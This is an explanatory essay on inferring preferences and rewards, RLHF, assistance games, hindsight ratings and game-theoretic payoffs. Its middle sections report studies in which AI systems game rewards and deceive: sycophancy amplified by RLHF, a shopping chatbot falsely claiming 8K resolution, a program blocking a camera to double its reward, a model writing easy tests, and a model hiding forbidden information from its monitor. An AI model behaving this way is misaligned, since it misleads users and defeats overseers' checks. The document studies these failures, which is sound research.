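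The formula uses only the differences between utilities, so adding a constant to every utility changes nothing. The size of a difference reflects how reliably a person chooses one option over the other, whereas in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory it reflects the risks she would accept. Almost everyone takes $11 over $10, so the model puts a wide gap between them, although the extra dollar hardly matters. Someone choosing between two careers may waver for months, so the model puts a narrow gap between them, even if the difference matters enormously.

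The model also treats errors as random. If people consistently favour something irrelevant, it counts that as part of what they value.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring a high total reward. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from the late 1990s, a program instead observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal.

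A constant reward function can make any behavior optimal. If every step brings the same reward whatever the person does, every policy earns the same total over a given number of steps, so whichever policy she follows is optimal. The program can rule out this reward function by assuming, as in the Bradley–Terry model, that people choose better options more often. Under that assumption, someone with a constant reward would act at random.

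Other ambiguities remain. Suppose a woman walks through a park on her way to work. A program that infers her rewards from her walks could assign 5 to entering the park and −5 to leaving it. The two cancel out on every walk to work, so this reward function fits her behaviour as well as one that ignores the park. But a machine using it would plan her day off as if she wanted to end up in the park.

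*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out which differences between reward functions various kinds of evidence leave undetected. The ambiguity doesn't always matter. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, someone who only wants the best policy for a task can use any reward function that has the same optimal policies as the true one. The park matters only when the task changes, and watching the woman on her days off as well would reduce the ambiguity. (Inferring players' utilities from how they play a game is harder, because their behaviour also depends on what they expect of each other.)

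### Reward models

Nobody can write down a reward function for good answers to every possible question, so AI developers learn one from human comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers now also use training data based on written principles, but human feedback still has a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

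Small biases in the scores can have large effects. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the training, in which the final probability of each answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model originally agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and every answer that agrees scores 1 point more than every answer that corrects the mistake. After training, the model will agree about 40% of the time if β is 1 and about 65% of the time if β is 2.

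Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward models usually favoured the truth. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

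Features other than agreement also influence scores. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to imitate human judgements favour longer answers, and that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are.

### Machines that know they don't know

RLHF trains the language model with the learned scores as its goal, whereas in an assistance game the machine stays uncertain about what the person wants. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and an assistant share a reward function, but only the human can observe the details that determine it, so the assistant has to learn them by interacting with her. The assistant's calculation resembles the one in adaptive utility, except that the unknown utility function is someone else's.

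Like the adviser who asked patients about gambles, the assistant should ask a question only if the answer is likely to improve its choice enough to be worth the trouble. It can also learn from the actions of the person it is helping. Suppose they are making either soup or salad, and only she knows which she wants. She could begin by chopping onions, which go into both dishes, or by fetching the soup pot. If she wants soup, she can show the assistant this by fetching the pot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes her as acting pedagogically if she chooses her actions partly to inform the assistant, and the assistant as acting pragmatically if it assumes she does so when interpreting them. A pragmatic assistant that sees her chop onions will infer that she probably wants salad, because she would have fetched the pot if she wanted soup. But this inference may be wrong if she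 wasn't trying to inform it. The same paper notes the concern that pragmatic assistants may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about the person.

Assistance games are hard to solve. Earlier studies mostly used environments with about ten or fewer possible goals, while *AssistanceZero* uses one with about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to both learn near-optimal policies in an online version of the game.

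A more basic limitation is that the human in a standard assistance game already knows what she wants. Someone who has never tasted a banana can't reveal through words or actions whether she would like it. The assistant could let her try one, but it would have to learn from what she thinks afterwards.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

People usually rate a chatbot's advice before they have acted on it. Their rating depends on how they expect things to turn out, so the chatbot can get a higher one by making them too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings given with hindsight would remove the incentive to encourage false optimism.

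In their main experiment, a chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products, while customers had to ask about the features. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product got −1. For a suitable product, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable option was $400 got 0.8.

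Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots on 10,000 comparisons by simulated customers, played by a larger language model. Some customers judged the service right after deciding what to buy. Others first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met their requirement. When customers judged immediately, satisfaction rose during training but true utility fell below zero, and one chatbot falsely claimed that televisions had 8K resolution. When customers saw the outcome first, both rose.

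The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Later rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
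| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, although one chatbot gave much worse advice. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can mislead, but the researchers had assigned the requirements, so participants already knew what they were supposed to want. Hindsight corrected their false beliefs about a product. The experiment did not test whether hindsight also helps people who are wrong about their own tastes.

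Later studies followed people using AI in everyday life. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then to rate it again when they received an email on a related subject. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One woman had relied on a chatbot when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

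The sample was tiny, and trust was the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). An email also doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her more wary of the chatbot's praise, so the surveys themselves may have lowered some ratings.

Sharma and colleagues had far more data, from over 500,000 interactions that users of the chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs up or down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to the AI. It was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values or judgement, often with regret. Some had sent messages that the AI had drafted and later felt that "it wasn't me". But when users had apparently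 come to believe something false, the share was above average, probably because most of them never found out and so had no reason to rate the conversation badly.

Some effects also take longer than a single conversation to appear. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with its users with AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more per conversation, but this benefit shrank over a month and didn't lead to better psychosocial health. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to promote well-being, proposes measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals.

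Hindsight is easier to use when a computer can check the outcome. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training in which a model scores an action again once the action's immediate result is visible. In *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), an agent predicts whether each action will succeed, and the training weights its wrong predictions differently.

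### Influencing the later rating

An AI that acts before it is rated may be able to change what the rater sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) showed that when people see only part of what happened, standard RLHF can reward an AI for making its results look better than they are. Delaying the rating until the outcome occurs doesn't solve this problem if the AI can affect the evidence about the outcome.

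*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple game. A program earns a reward for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. A program trained to maximise its total reward learned to block the camera with one box, then push both into the hole and collect the reward twice.

In a more realistic experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. The model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy. Its code earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests.

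Their remedy, MONA, trains each step only on an overseer's judgement of that step, including a forecast of how useful it will be later. The model no longer gains by writing easy tests, because passing them doesn't add to the reward for having written them. The resulting model had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. When Farquhar and colleagues then based approval on simulated outcomes in a task about loan applications, the model again learned to pass on forbidden information in ways that its monitor didn't detect.

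They present this as a warning about hindsight feedback. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes are safe because they don't have to depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. That is true of a television's resolution, which the chatbot can't change, but the argument is less convincing when an AI's earlier actions help determine the outcome, as they did in the loan task.

But MONA relies on forecasts, and bad forecasts misled the shoppers. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and they accept that it can't prevent flattery that takes only a single answer. It also discourages good plans that the overseer can't understand, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the result with the camera, but programs whose approval came from a learned model didn't yet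 perform as well as those with perfect approval.

Later ratings seem better for advice about facts that the adviser can't alter and the user will eventually discover. Forecasts seem safer when an AI works for a long time and produces much of the evidence about its own success. Neither is reliable for an unfamiliar outcome that people predict badly and an AI can influence.

An assistant could also earn a better rating by making the last few minutes of an episode pleasant, because people remember the end so well. Or it could change what raters value. For example, it might persuade the woman deciding about adoption to go ahead, and she might then come to care most about family. She may later give its advice a high and sincere rating, even if she understood every consequence beforehand and would have rejected adoption by the values she held then.

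## What a payoff in a game has to include

The woman deciding about adoption has to ask what each outcome would be worth to her. In a game, the answer can also depend on what the other players get, intended and expected. Standard game theory represents what a player cares about by her payoff, the utility she assigns to each way the game can end. A payoff can reflect what everyone gets and the choices they made, but payoffs that depend on what the players believe or expect require an extension of the theory. Anyone filling in a payoff matrix therefore has to know how the players feel about each other before they make a move.

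### Money and utility

Suppose Ann and Ben must each choose, without consulting the other, between taking $1 and having an experimenter give the other person $3. The table lists Ann's money first.

| | Ben gives | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gives | $3, $3 | $0, $4 |
| Ann takes | $4, $0 | $1, $1 |

If they care only about their own money, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by taking, whatever the other does, but they both end up with less than if they had both given. Now suppose that each of them values a dollar for the other person half as much as a dollar of their own. Giving costs 1 and brings a benefit of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so their utilities are:

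| | Ben gives | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gives | 4.5, 4.5 | 2, 4 |
| Ann takes | 4, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Ann should now give no matter what Ben does, and Ben should give no matter what Ann does. The amounts of money are the same as before, but the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If an experimenter sees them both give, that is no evidence that they are irrational.

In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) argues that experimenters have often confused money with utility, especially in ultimatum games. In his simplified version, Ann can offer Ben half of $100, which he has to accept, or offer him $10 and keep $90. If Ben refuses the $10, neither gets anything. Economists used to predict that Ann would offer $10 and Ben would take it. But in many experiments with such games, proposers offered a sizeable share and responders refused small ones.

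Some researchers took these results as evidence against backward induction, which works out the last choice first. Weibull replies that the prediction rests on five assumptions: Ben prefers $10 to nothing, he acts on that preference, Ann knows this, she prefers $90 to an equal split, and she acts on what she knows and wants. The experiments show only that at least one of these assumptions is false. If Ben would rather refuse than accept $10 from someone who keeps $90, and Ann knows it, backward induction predicts that she will offer him half.

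Ben may also care about more than the final amounts. Weibull cites an experiment in which Armin Falk and colleagues found that people's willingness to refuse an offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. Their result suggests that more people would accept the $10 if Ann's only alternative had been to keep the whole $100. Weibull also guesses that most people would take the $10 if there were no proposer and they were choosing between that result and nothing for anyone. "$10 for Ben and $90 for Ann" therefore has no fixed value for Ben across games. Savage dealt with awkward cases by describing outcomes in more detail, and here the description has to include the other offers Ann could have made.

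### Can such a theory be tested?

One objection is that payoffs that include everything can explain anything. Whenever Ben refuses money, a theorist can say he must have preferred to refuse it. The objection is fair if the theorist infers the payoffs from the same choice they are supposed to explain.

Weibull proposes measuring preferences separately. The experimenter asks Ben to rank the three ways the game could go, then uses his ranking to predict what he will do. If Ben ranks accepting $10 above refusing it and then refuses, the prediction has failed. But if he expects Ann to see his ranking before they play, he has a reason to lie, because she will offer him half if she believes he would refuse $10. Weibull suggests, among other things, having people play against imaginary opponents whose preferences the experimenter specifies.

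Theorists can also limit what the payoffs may contain. For example, a theory in which people care only about how much money they and others end up with implies that Ben's response won't depend on Ann's other options. Falk and colleagues' results count against that theory, so it was testable.

Even accurate payoffs may not be enough to predict behaviour. Weibull cites a study in which Eric Johnson and colleagues used software to track which parts of a bargaining game people considered. Many never looked at the later stages when making their earlier decisions, so backward induction would describe their reasoning poorly whatever their payoffs were.

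### When each player's utility depends on the other's

Weibull's method of ranking can fail to identify a single set of payoffs when people's preferences depend on each other's preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben will divide $100, and the divider can either split it equally or keep $90. Each of them wants to share equally if the other would do so, and to keep $90 if the other would. Two sets of payoffs are then consistent, one in which both are generous and one in which both are selfish. An experimenter who studied Ann alone couldn't tell which game they were playing.

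When players' preferences depend on each other's, sometimes no set of payoffs is consistent. Weibull imagines a younger brother who always wants to have the same preferences as his older brother, while the older brother always wants his to differ. Weibull suggests asking players to rank the results, showing everyone the rankings and asking again until nobody changes their mind, but the brothers might keep changing theirs forever. Weibull expects preferences to be independent in most games that matter to economists, but regards ultimatum games as one of the worst cases.

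In a simple mathematical version of the problem, each person's utility includes part of the other's:

u₁ = x₁ + 0.5 × u₂

u₂ = x₂ + 0.5 × u₁

Suppose Ann and Ben have dinner together, and each person's utility is the value of their own meal plus half the other's utility. Ann's meal is worth x₁ = 10 to her and Ben's is worth x₂ = 4 to him, so u₁ = 10 + 0.5 × u₂ and u₂ = 4 + 0.5 × u₁. Substituting the second equation into the first gives u₁ = 10 + 0.5 × (4 + 0.5 × u₁), or u₁ = 12 + 0.25 × u₁. Ann's utility is therefore 16, and Ben's is 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12.

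The same numbers result if each of them keeps reacting to the other's enjoyment. Ann starts at 10 and Ben at 4. Her pleasure in his enjoyment raises her to 12, and his pleasure in hers raises him to 9. After another round they are at 14.5 and 10, then at 15 and 11.25, and each further round brings them closer to 16 and 12.

If a is the weight Ann gives to Ben's utility and b is the weight he gives to hers, the general solution for Ann is

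u₁ = (x₁ + a × x₂) / (1 − a × b)

The product a × b is the fraction of any increase in Ann's utility that comes back to her through Ben. If it is less than 1, each repetition of the effect is smaller than the last and the total is finite. Dividing by 1 − a × b then only multiplies all her utilities by the same positive number, which doesn't affect her choices. Ann would give up one unit of x₁ for two units of x₂ however much Ben cares about her, as long as the product is below 1.

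If the product reaches 1, the effect returns at full strength each time. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, borrow an example from David Pearce in which each person's utility is 1 plus the other's. Then u₁ would have to equal u₁ + 2, which is impossible.

Above 1, the equations have a solution, but it makes no sense. If both weights were 2, the dinner would give Ann a utility of −6 and Ben a utility of −8, since 10 + 2 × (−8) = −6 and 4 + 2 × (−6) = −8. A better meal for either person would then make both of them worse off, although both like good food and wish each other well. The step-by-step reactions don't lead to this solution either. If Ann's meal were worse by 1, Ben's utility would fall by 2, hers would fall by another 4, and so on without limit.

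Nonlinear equations can have more than one solution. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, both can be 0 or both can be 1, so a couple could be either miserable together or happy together. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when systems like these give every person a unique utility function over what everyone receives. For two people who wish each other well and have linear equations, the product of the weights they put on each other's utility must be below 1.

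An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own choice. Suppose a system avoids all these problems, and each player's utility depends only on her own action and on the other players' utilities, and changes continuously with those utilities. Ray and Vohra proved that in every equilibrium of such a system, no player can be made better off without making another worse off, whether the players love each other, hate each other or do some of both.

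In a prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is worse for both players than cooperation, so its payoffs can't come from a system of this kind. Each player's payoff depends directly on the other's action. When Ben takes the dollar, Ann loses $3 that he could have given her, however happy or unhappy he is. Most games therefore can't be described just by listing how much the players care about each other's happiness.

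### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

*Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) introduced games in which a player's utility can depend on what the players believe. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended the theory, for example to cases where utility depends on beliefs that change during the game.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, give the example of a taxi passenger who feels guilty if she tips less than the driver expects. Her utility is

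money she keeps − θ × (tip he expects − tip she gives)

where θ measures how strongly she feels guilt, and the bracket counts as zero if she gives at least what he expects. Suppose she has $20 and θ is 2. If she tips $3 and the driver expected $3, her utility is 17. If he expected $5, it is 17 − 2 × 2 = 13, and she would have done better to tip $5, which gives her 15.

Whenever θ is greater than 1, she gives exactly what she thinks he expects. Any tip she can afford can therefore be an equilibrium, provided that both of them expect it. A $3 tip is worth 17 to her in the equilibrium where the driver expects $3, but it would be worth only 13 in the one where he expects $5. Since she can't see what he expected, she may not know her own payoff even after the ride is over. (The formula can't be right for every expectation, because a driver who expected her whole wallet would probably annoy her.)

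In Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory of kindness, players can have preferences that an ordinary payoff matrix can't represent. Suppose Ann prefers opera and Ben prefers boxing. Each gets 1 from going together to their own favourite, 0.5 from going together to the other's, and 0 from going separately. In one equilibrium, they both go to the boxing. In another, each goes alone to their own favourite, because each sees the other's refusal to join them as unkind and wants to be unkind in return. Ben is at the boxing in both cases, yet Ann strictly prefers to join him in the first and to stay away in the second. A matrix that gives her a single number for each combination of actions can't represent both preferences.

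A person's own plans can have a similar effect, even when nobody else is involved. Suppose a woman can take $70 for certain or an even chance of $200 or nothing. Each dollar she gets adds one unit of utility, and each dollar she falls short of what she expected subtracts one. If she plans to take the $70, taking it is worth 70, while switching to the gamble is worth 100 − 0.5 × 70 = 65 on average. If she plans to gamble, she expects $100, so gambling is worth 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average, while switching to the $70 is worth 70 − 30 = 40. In both cases she does better by keeping to her plan, because the utility of each option depends on what she planned.

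In Ruffle's *Gift giving with emotions*, the players' utility depends on the surprise, disappointment, embarrassment and pride that come from comparing the gift with what they expected. Whether the equilibrium is to give or not to give depends on those expectations and the cost of the gift.

### An experiment on guilt

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested whether people avoid letting others down. They paired participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, as A and B. If A opted out, each got $5. If A trusted B, B could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gave A $12 unless it came up 1. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had rolled.

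Let τ be the probability that B thinks A gave to B's rolling, and let γ be B's sensitivity to guilt. A believed roll is worth $10 to A on average, so B's utility from not rolling is

14 − γ × 10 × τ

Rolling is worth 10, so B should roll if γ × τ is greater than 0.4. Someone with a γ of 0.8, for example, should roll if τ is above 50%. The theory therefore predicts that people who think others expect more of them will roll more often.

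After everyone had chosen, the researchers asked the B players to estimate the average guess about rolling made by the A players who had trusted, and paid $5 for an estimate within five percentage points. In two versions of the experiment, one player could first send the other a written message.

| | B players who rolled | Average guess of those who rolled | Average guess of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
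| No messages | 44% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| Message from B to A | 67% | 73.2% | 45.1% |
| Message from A to B | 39% | 69.6% | 50.0% |

In each version, B players who rolled thought that A players expected more of them. Promises seemed to matter most. Across this game and a similar one in which opting out paid $7, 79% of the B players who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who could send a message but made no promise. This is hard to explain with theories about repaying kindness. If A believes the promise, A expects B to end up with $10 instead of $14, so trusting B is less kind.

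The guesses don't prove that guilt caused the rolling, because someone who has already decided to roll may assume that other people expected it. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* ruled out another explanation, that people behave well because the experimenter is watching, by repeating the experiment with a double-blind procedure. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

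Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of a promise from that of the other person's expectations. He found that changed expectations couldn't explain the effect of promises, and concluded that people want to keep their word for its own sake. But other experimenters have changed what promisors believed the other person expected, and this did affect their behaviour. Promisors are probably motivated both by keeping their word and by meeting the other person's expectations. These players' payoffs clearly include more than money, though it is less clear what else they include.

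### Types and a common prior

So far, the players have known each other's payoffs, or at least the formulas behind them. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) considers players who don't. Ann may know that Ben wants only money, but not how much risk he would take to get more of it. Her best choice then depends on what she believes about his utilities, what she thinks he believes about hers, what she thinks he thinks she believes about his, and so on without end.

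Harsanyi avoided this endless sequence by imagining that chance first assigns each player a type. A type is the player's private information, including what she knows about her own payoffs. Each player learns only her own type, but they all know the probability of every combination of types. Economists call these shared probabilities a common prior.

Suppose that in the stag hunt, Ann and Ben can each be one of two types. Stag lovers have the same utilities as before, with 1 for a shared stag, 0.7 for a hare and 0 for hunting a stag alone. Hare lovers get 1.2 from a hare, so they always hunt hares. The common prior is:

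| | Ben loves stag | Ben loves hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ann loves stag | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ann loves hare | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If Ann loves stag, she thinks the probability that Ben does too is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. If she expects stag-loving Bens to hunt stags, doing the same is worth 0.8 to her, which is better than 0.7 for a hare. Ben can reason in the same way, so there is an equilibrium in which both types hunt what they love. If their tastes were unrelated, with an even chance of each, hunting a stag would be worth at most 0.5. Two stag lovers would then both hunt hares. (They might do so even with the original table, if each expected it of the other.)

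The table also determines all of the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. If Ann loves stag, she thinks there is an 80% chance that Ben is 80% sure she does, and a 20% chance that he thinks the probability is only 20%. Harsanyi could fit other kinds of ignorance into the same framework. For instance, if Ann doesn't know whether Ben owns a spear, she can assume that he always has the option of using one, but that he gets an extremely low payoff from using it if he doesn't own one.

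The common prior is a demanding assumption, because it means that players disagree only when they have different information. It is plausible if Ann and Ben come from a village where everyone knows how common each taste is, but much less plausible for an outcome nobody has experienced, because there is no shared record to base the probabilities on. In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul question the assumption and are dissatisfied with justifications of equilibrium that depend on it. Harsanyi extended his theory to players whose beliefs don't come from a single prior.

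A player can know her type without knowing what every outcome is worth to her. Harsanyi allowed for facts about payoffs that no player knows, and averaged over them. Suppose Ann has never eaten stag, and a shared one is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.5 to her. Her payoff in the game from sharing one is then 1. Her payoff can also depend on Ben's type, for example if only he knows whether the local stags are diseased.

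This is the same average as in adaptive utility, so Ann's candidate utility functions must be commensurable. But she doesn't need a common scale for Ben's two types, because she only needs to know how likely he is to hunt a stag. Multiplying all of a hare lover's utilities by ten wouldn't change what he hunts. The average is enough for a single hunt, but if she and Ben will hunt together again, she also has to consider what she could learn from the first meal.

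## Players who learn their payoffs by playing

When Ann and Ben share their first stag, each finds out how much they like it. A single agent can't expect to lose by learning her own tastes, because she can always ignore what she learns, but two players can. Suppose they will hunt twice, a hare is worth 0.7 to each of them, and a shared stag is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.5 to each, independently of the other. If the first meal taught them nothing, they would share another stag on the second day, which would be worth 1 to each on average. If the first meal reveals both their tastes to both of them, they will hunt a second stag only if both like it, which has a probability of 25%, and otherwise they will both hunt hares. The second day is then worth only 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.9 to each on average. Ann gains from learning her own taste, but she loses more from Ben learning his,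 because he may find that he prefers hare.

Learning is also harder than it was for the woman buying fruit. Ann observes only the payoff of what she and Ben actually do. If she goes after a stag while he hunts hares, she goes hungry and still doesn't know how stag tastes. Ben may change his behaviour while she is learning, so a choice that had a high payoff last week may have a low one today even though her tastes are the same. Her experiments can also hurt Ben, who gets nothing if she tries hunting hares on a day when he is counting on her help with a stag.

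### Staying with a wrong belief

Suppose Ann and Ben try to bake a pie every week. Each brings a basket of red or blue berries without consulting the other, and they can bake a pie only if both bring the same kind. One kind makes a delicious pie and the other a horrible one.

| | Ben brings red | Ben brings blue |
|---|---|---|
| Ann brings red | 1, 1 if red is delicious; −1, −1 if red is horrible | 0, 0 |
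| Ann brings blue | 0, 0 | 1, 1 if blue is delicious; −1, −1 if blue is horrible |

Ann is certain that red berries are the delicious ones, and Ben is certain that blue ones are. Ann should bring red whatever she expects Ben to do, because she believes it gets her 1 instead of 0 if he brings red, and 0 instead of −1 if he brings blue. Ben has the same reason to bring blue. They therefore never bake a pie, and every week each gets the 0 they expected. One of them is wrong and could raise both payoffs to 1 by switching, but neither will ever see any evidence of this. The numbers come from *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1996).

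The two are in a self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) defined this in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* as a situation where each player's strategy is the best response to her beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when everyone plays this way. They may be wrong about what would happen if someone did something else. Unlike the equilibria in the last section, which economists call Nash equilibria, a self-confirming equilibrium can leave a player with a better choice that she doesn't know about. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, traces the idea to work by Pierpaolo Battigalli in 1987.

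Which mistakes can last depends on what the players observe. Formenti proves that more informative feedback leaves fewer self-confirming equilibria, for a version in which players also worry that all their theories may be wrong. If Ann and Ben could see which berry was delicious, they couldn't stay wrong. Seeing their own payoffs doesn't help them, because unmatched baskets are worth 0 whichever berry is delicious. But if the leftover berries were worth 0.1 to each of them when red was the delicious kind and 0.2 when blue was, they would learn which was delicious in the first week. According to *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (2018), self-confirming and Nash equilibria coincide if players see their own payoffs and their own actions don't affect what they learn about everything else. Ben doesn't meet the second condition, because he can find out how a red pie tastes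 only by bringing red.

Experience in other situations can also correct a mistake. In another example from Dekel and colleagues, a single player has different tastes on different days. For instance, a woman might decide each morning, before she can see the water, whether to swim in a lake. Staying at home is worth 0, and calm water and waves are equally likely.

| | Calm water | Waves |
|---|---|---|
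| She feels brave | 1 | 2 |
| She feels timid | 2 | −1 |

When she feels brave, she always swims. When she feels timid, swimming is worth 0.5 on average, but if she believes there are always waves on those days, she stays home and never finds out that she is wrong. If she instead believes that the waves are unrelated to her mood, she will learn from her swims on brave days that half of all days are calm, and she will start swimming on timid days too.

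Ben might also escape if he were less certain. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that red is delicious. He loses 0.8 on average by bringing red once, but if red is delicious, he can have a pie worth 1 every week from then on. On this reasoning alone, he should try red if he expects at least nine more weeks of baking afterwards. He has a stronger reason if he understands why Ann keeps bringing red, because he then knows that a horrible red pie would change her mind and they would both bring blue from then on. He would get 1 every week after the experiment, whichever berry was delicious, so the experiment would be worthwhile even if only one more week remained.

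Dekel and colleagues leave out this kind of teaching. Their players care only about the current round and draw no conclusions about why others act as they do. This assumption makes sense in a large population where strangers meet at random, because if Ben taught Ann something, only her later partners would benefit. It is much less plausible for two friends who bake together every week. Dekel and colleagues think lasting disagreement is unusual even among strangers, since players who observe enough to learn how others play tend to learn the disputed facts as well.

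What patient players try also depends on what they know about each other's payoffs. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) studies players who meet a new opponent each period and see only the response to the signal they sent. Long-lived players experiment with every signal that they think might do substantially better than their current one. Suppose a worker wonders whether a doctorate would get her a very high wage. If she knows enough about employers' payoffs to see that none of them would gain by offering that wage, she won't waste time getting a doctorate to find out. But if no worker tries a signal, employers never learn what kind of worker would send it, so they keep their original beliefs about it, right or wrong.

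### Setting prices before anyone knows the values

A company that runs its customers' software on shared machines can organise the experiments itself. It must decide who gets faster service and what they pay for it, although customers may not know what faster service is worth to them until they have used it.

If they did know, the company could use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG, named after three economists. Every agent reports how much she values each possible outcome. The rule selects the outcome with the highest total value, counting the seller's costs, and charges each agent for the loss that her presence causes everyone else:

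price = highest total value the others could have had without her − total value the others get now

Suppose there is one fast server, worth 0.9 to Ann, 0.6 to Ben and 0.2 to Carla. Ann gets it. Without her, Ben would have had it, so she pays 0.6 and gains 0.3. The others pay nothing. Once an agent has paid, her utility equals the total value of the chosen outcome minus an amount that her own report can't affect. She therefore does best when the outcome has the highest total value, so she has no reason to lie about her own value. If Ben claimed the server was worth 1 to him, he would win it and pay 0.9 for something worth 0.6.

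*VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) adapts the VCG mechanism for agents who don't know their values in advance. In each round, the mechanism chooses an outcome and sets the prices. Each agent then uses what she received and reports how much it was worth to her, which varies randomly around a fixed average. She can lie in these reports. The mechanism uses past reports to make later choices.

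The researchers compare the results after T rounds with what VCG would have achieved if everyone had known the average values from the start. They define three shortfalls, which they call regrets:

- The welfare regret is the loss in total value to the agents and the seller.
- The agents' regret is the loss in the agents' utility, which is value minus price, added up over all the agents.
- The seller's regret is the loss in the seller's utility, which is revenue minus costs.

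They multiply the welfare regret by the number of agents, n, and then take the largest of the three. They proved that in the hardest cases, even if everyone is honest, this number is on average at least

(n − 1)^(4/3) × T^(2/3) / 50

once T is at least 128n. The difficulty comes from the prices. Ann should nearly always have the server, but her price depends on what it is worth to Ben, and the mechanism can learn that only by giving it to him. Each time it does, it wastes 0.3. After m such rounds, the estimate of Ben's value will typically be wrong by an amount proportional to 1/√m. If Ann's price is wrong by that much in most of the T rounds, the errors add up to about T/√m. She bears the loss if the price is too high, and the seller bears it if the price is too low. Small values of m make the pricing errors large, and large values waste the server. The two losses balance when m is proportional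 to T^(2/3), and each is then also proportional to T^(2/3).

Someone choosing only for herself can usually keep her regret over T rounds to about √T, because she can drop an option once she knows it is worse, without finding out how much worse. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. In both cases, the average loss per round shrinks as T grows.

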